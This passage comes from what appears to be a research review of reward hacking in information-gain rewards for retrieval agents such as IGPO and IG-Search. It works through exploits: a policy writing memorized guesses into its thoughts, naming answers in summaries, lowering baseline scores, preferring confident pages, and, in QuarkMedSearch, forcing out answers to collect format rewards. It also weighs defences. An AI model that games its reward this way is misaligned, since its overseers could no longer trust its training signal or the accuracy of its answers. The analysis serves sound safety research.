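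**Stating a guess.** Suppose an IGPO agent has found no evidence but can recall a likely answer, and the scoring model gives that answer a probability of 0.2. The agent writes the guess in its next thought. Because the scoring model's input includes that thought, the guess's probability rises to 0.9. If the guess is right, the gain is ln(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50 nats. If it is wrong, the combined probability of all other answers falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and if the correct answer's probability falls in proportion, the gain is −2.08 nats.

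| Chance that the guess is right | Average gain (nats) | Average if losses count a tenth (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.36 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 1.16 |

If 0.2 was an accurate estimate, the guess lowers the average reward, as it should under a proper scoring rule. It raises the average reward only if it is right more than 58% of the time. This can happen when the policy's immediate token probabilities understate how often it can answer correctly, for instance because it produces the right answer only after some reasoning. The turn is then rewarded for an answer the policy had memorized, regardless of what the search returned. If losses are scaled down to a tenth of their size, even a guess that is wrong four times out of five raises the average reward.

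**Naming an answer in the summary.** IG-Search reduces losses to a tenth of their size and replaces the agent's summary in the comparison context. A summary that names the correct answer can therefore raise the gain even if the documents never mention that answer. A summary that lists ten candidate answers without any evidence might also earn the separate reward for containing the reference answer.

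The closest test of this exploit is the version that kept the original summary in the comparison context, so that naming an answer raises both scores. That version was almost as accurate as the full method, so the full method's accuracy probably doesn't depend on the exploit. The comparison does not show how often summaries named answers that the documents didn't support.

Liang and colleagues also measured the share of searches whose documents contained the reference answer. The policy can't change this share by writing summaries. During training, it was consistently higher for IG-Search than for AutoRefine and Search-R1. This is good evidence that IG-Search improved retrieval, although part of the measured gain could still come from the agent's own text.

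Another argument against hacking is that the average gains of first, second and third searches stayed apart, whereas a policy that inflated all gains uniformly would have made them converge. This argument is weak, because adding the same amount to each average leaves the differences unchanged. A policy that named its best guess after the first search would also produce a large first gain and small later ones, which is the observed pattern.

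**Lowering the starting score.** A policy can also raise the gain by making the answer less probable in the comparison context. In IG-Search, that context includes the agent's thought and query. For the second search in the two-search Wundt example, the score was −1.15 with random documents and −0.41 with the real ones, a gain of 0.74. If a confused thought lowered the first score to −2.50 and the score with the real documents stayed at −0.41, the gain would rise to 2.09. IG-Search doesn't add its bonus to the thought's tokens, so it would reinforce such thoughts only indirectly.

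In IGPO, all attempts at a question start from the same score, so no attempt can gain an advantage over the others by lowering that score. Training could make the policy forget answers, which would leave more room for later gains, but the update doesn't directly reward this because it treats the gains as fixed numbers.

**Preferring persuasive pages.** A page that states the correct answer in one confident sentence may raise that answer's probability more than a careful page that only implies it. Training could then favour queries that find confident pages. This may do little harm on the training questions, because confident pages with wrong answers lower the reward. There is no such check on a user's question, so the preference could lead the agent to confident but false pages. The fixed Wikipedia collection in IG-Search leaves little room for this preference, but IGPO's live web search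 leaves more.

### IGPO's claim of robustness

Wang and colleagues state that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking". When they trained on the gain alone, without an outcome reward, training was stable and matched or beat GRPO on average. They argue that a flawed reward would soon have made training collapse.

This shows that the policy found no disastrous exploit in those training runs. Less harmful exploits could still exist, because average accuracy combines the benefit of better searches with any harm from hacking. Training on the gain alone gave lower accuracy than training on the outcome reward on all three single-hop sets. If the policy trained on the gain had the higher average gain on those sets, which is likely but not reported, the two policies meet the definition of a hackable pair. The cause may be harmless, since the gain does not train the answer turn, but the result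 contradicts the idea that a higher gain always means better answers.

Their second piece of evidence is the experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred the removed answers from the agents' reasoning, for questions both agents had answered correctly. They designed it to detect correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. For the 7B models, Gemini's success rate was three points higher with IGPO's traces than with GRPO's. The difference was largest on MuSiQue (83.0% versus 76.1%), and there was none on PopQA.

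The test removes the agent's final answer, but the same answer can remain in its earlier thoughts. In the question about Augusta Marie's mother, the agent's last thought says that the Duchess was born on 22 November 1610, so Gemini only has to copy the date. Gemini could also copy it if the agent had written the date from memory after a useless search. A policy that had learned to state its guesses would therefore do better on this test, so a higher score could come from either clearer reasoning or hacking. The selected questions also exclude every case in which an exploit led to a wrong answer.

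Gemini recovered more answers from the 3B agents' traces than from those of the more accurate 7B agents. The questions both 3B agents answered correctly were probably easier, but the test may also measure how plainly an agent states its answer.

Wang and colleagues add that IGPO's relative improvement over GRPO was larger on the three out-of-domain question sets than on the four in-domain ones, and that they would expect the opposite if the policy had learned faulty shortcuts. But the relative improvement was larger because GRPO scored lower on the out-of-domain sets. In absolute terms, the final version of IGPO improved on GRPO slightly less out of domain, by 7.9 F1 points against 8.6 for the 7B model and by 16.5 against 16.7 for the 3B model. A larger improvement out of domain would not rule out a habit of stating guesses anyway, because that habit would carry over to new factual questions.

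One direct test is to delete the agent's thoughts and score the same trajectories again. If most of the gain remained, that would show it came from the documents. The claim that IGPO resists hacking has not been tested this way, and the evidence supports only the narrower claim that training stayed stable.

### Defences

The most common defence, and the one with the strongest evidence, is to keep the outcome reward, so that a policy loses reward if an exploit leads to wrong answers. IGPO did much better with both rewards than with the gain alone, and in *InfoPO* the balance between the two determined whether targeted or generic questions earned more. However, the outcome reward can't discourage a correct guess, which earns both rewards. It also gives no guidance when every attempt at a question fails. On such questions, the size of IG-Search's bonus for a query averaged about 0.21 throughout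 training, with no difference in outcomes to counteract it.

A second defence is to use a scoring model that the policy can't change. In Dr. Free, Qian and colleagues score questions with the original model in the first round of training, and with the previous round's solver after that. The question writer therefore can't raise its reward by altering the scoring model during a round, though it can still learn to exploit that model's fixed errors. No experiment described here compares the amount of hacking with frozen and updated scoring models, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. CIGPO trained stably with a frozen copy, but TIPS was more accurate when it replaced the copy every 200 steps.

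Wang, Wang and colleagues score the documents without the policy's own text, so guesses in its thoughts and summaries can't reach the scoring model directly. They did not test the effect of this choice separately. A guess can still reach the scoring model through the search engine. If the agent searches for "Robert Zemeckis Best Picture", the results will probably contain his name whether or not they support the answer. Checking a guess is a sensible use of search, so a program can't simply forbid such queries.

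A program can also check each output and reward the gain only if the output is valid. In Dr. Free, for example, the question writer's reward is at most 0.2 if a question has the wrong format or its answer is missing from the supporting passages. The published ablations change the chains, the shortcuts and the type of reward but keep these checks, so they don't show how much hacking the checks prevent.

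*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training a medical search agent, although its reward does not use information gain. Models learned to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before they ran out of context, to collect a reward for correct format. The new reward is 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0 for any wrong answer. Lin and colleagues say this removes the incentive, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

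The same rule would defeat the purpose of an information-gain reward, because an agent would earn nothing for a useful search in a failed attempt. Requiring only a valid format would still reward such searches, and the high gains of CIGPO's malformed trajectories suggest that this check is needed. Requiring the answer to appear in the documents, as Dr. Free does for its questions, would block more exploits but would also withhold the reward for retrieving bridge documents.
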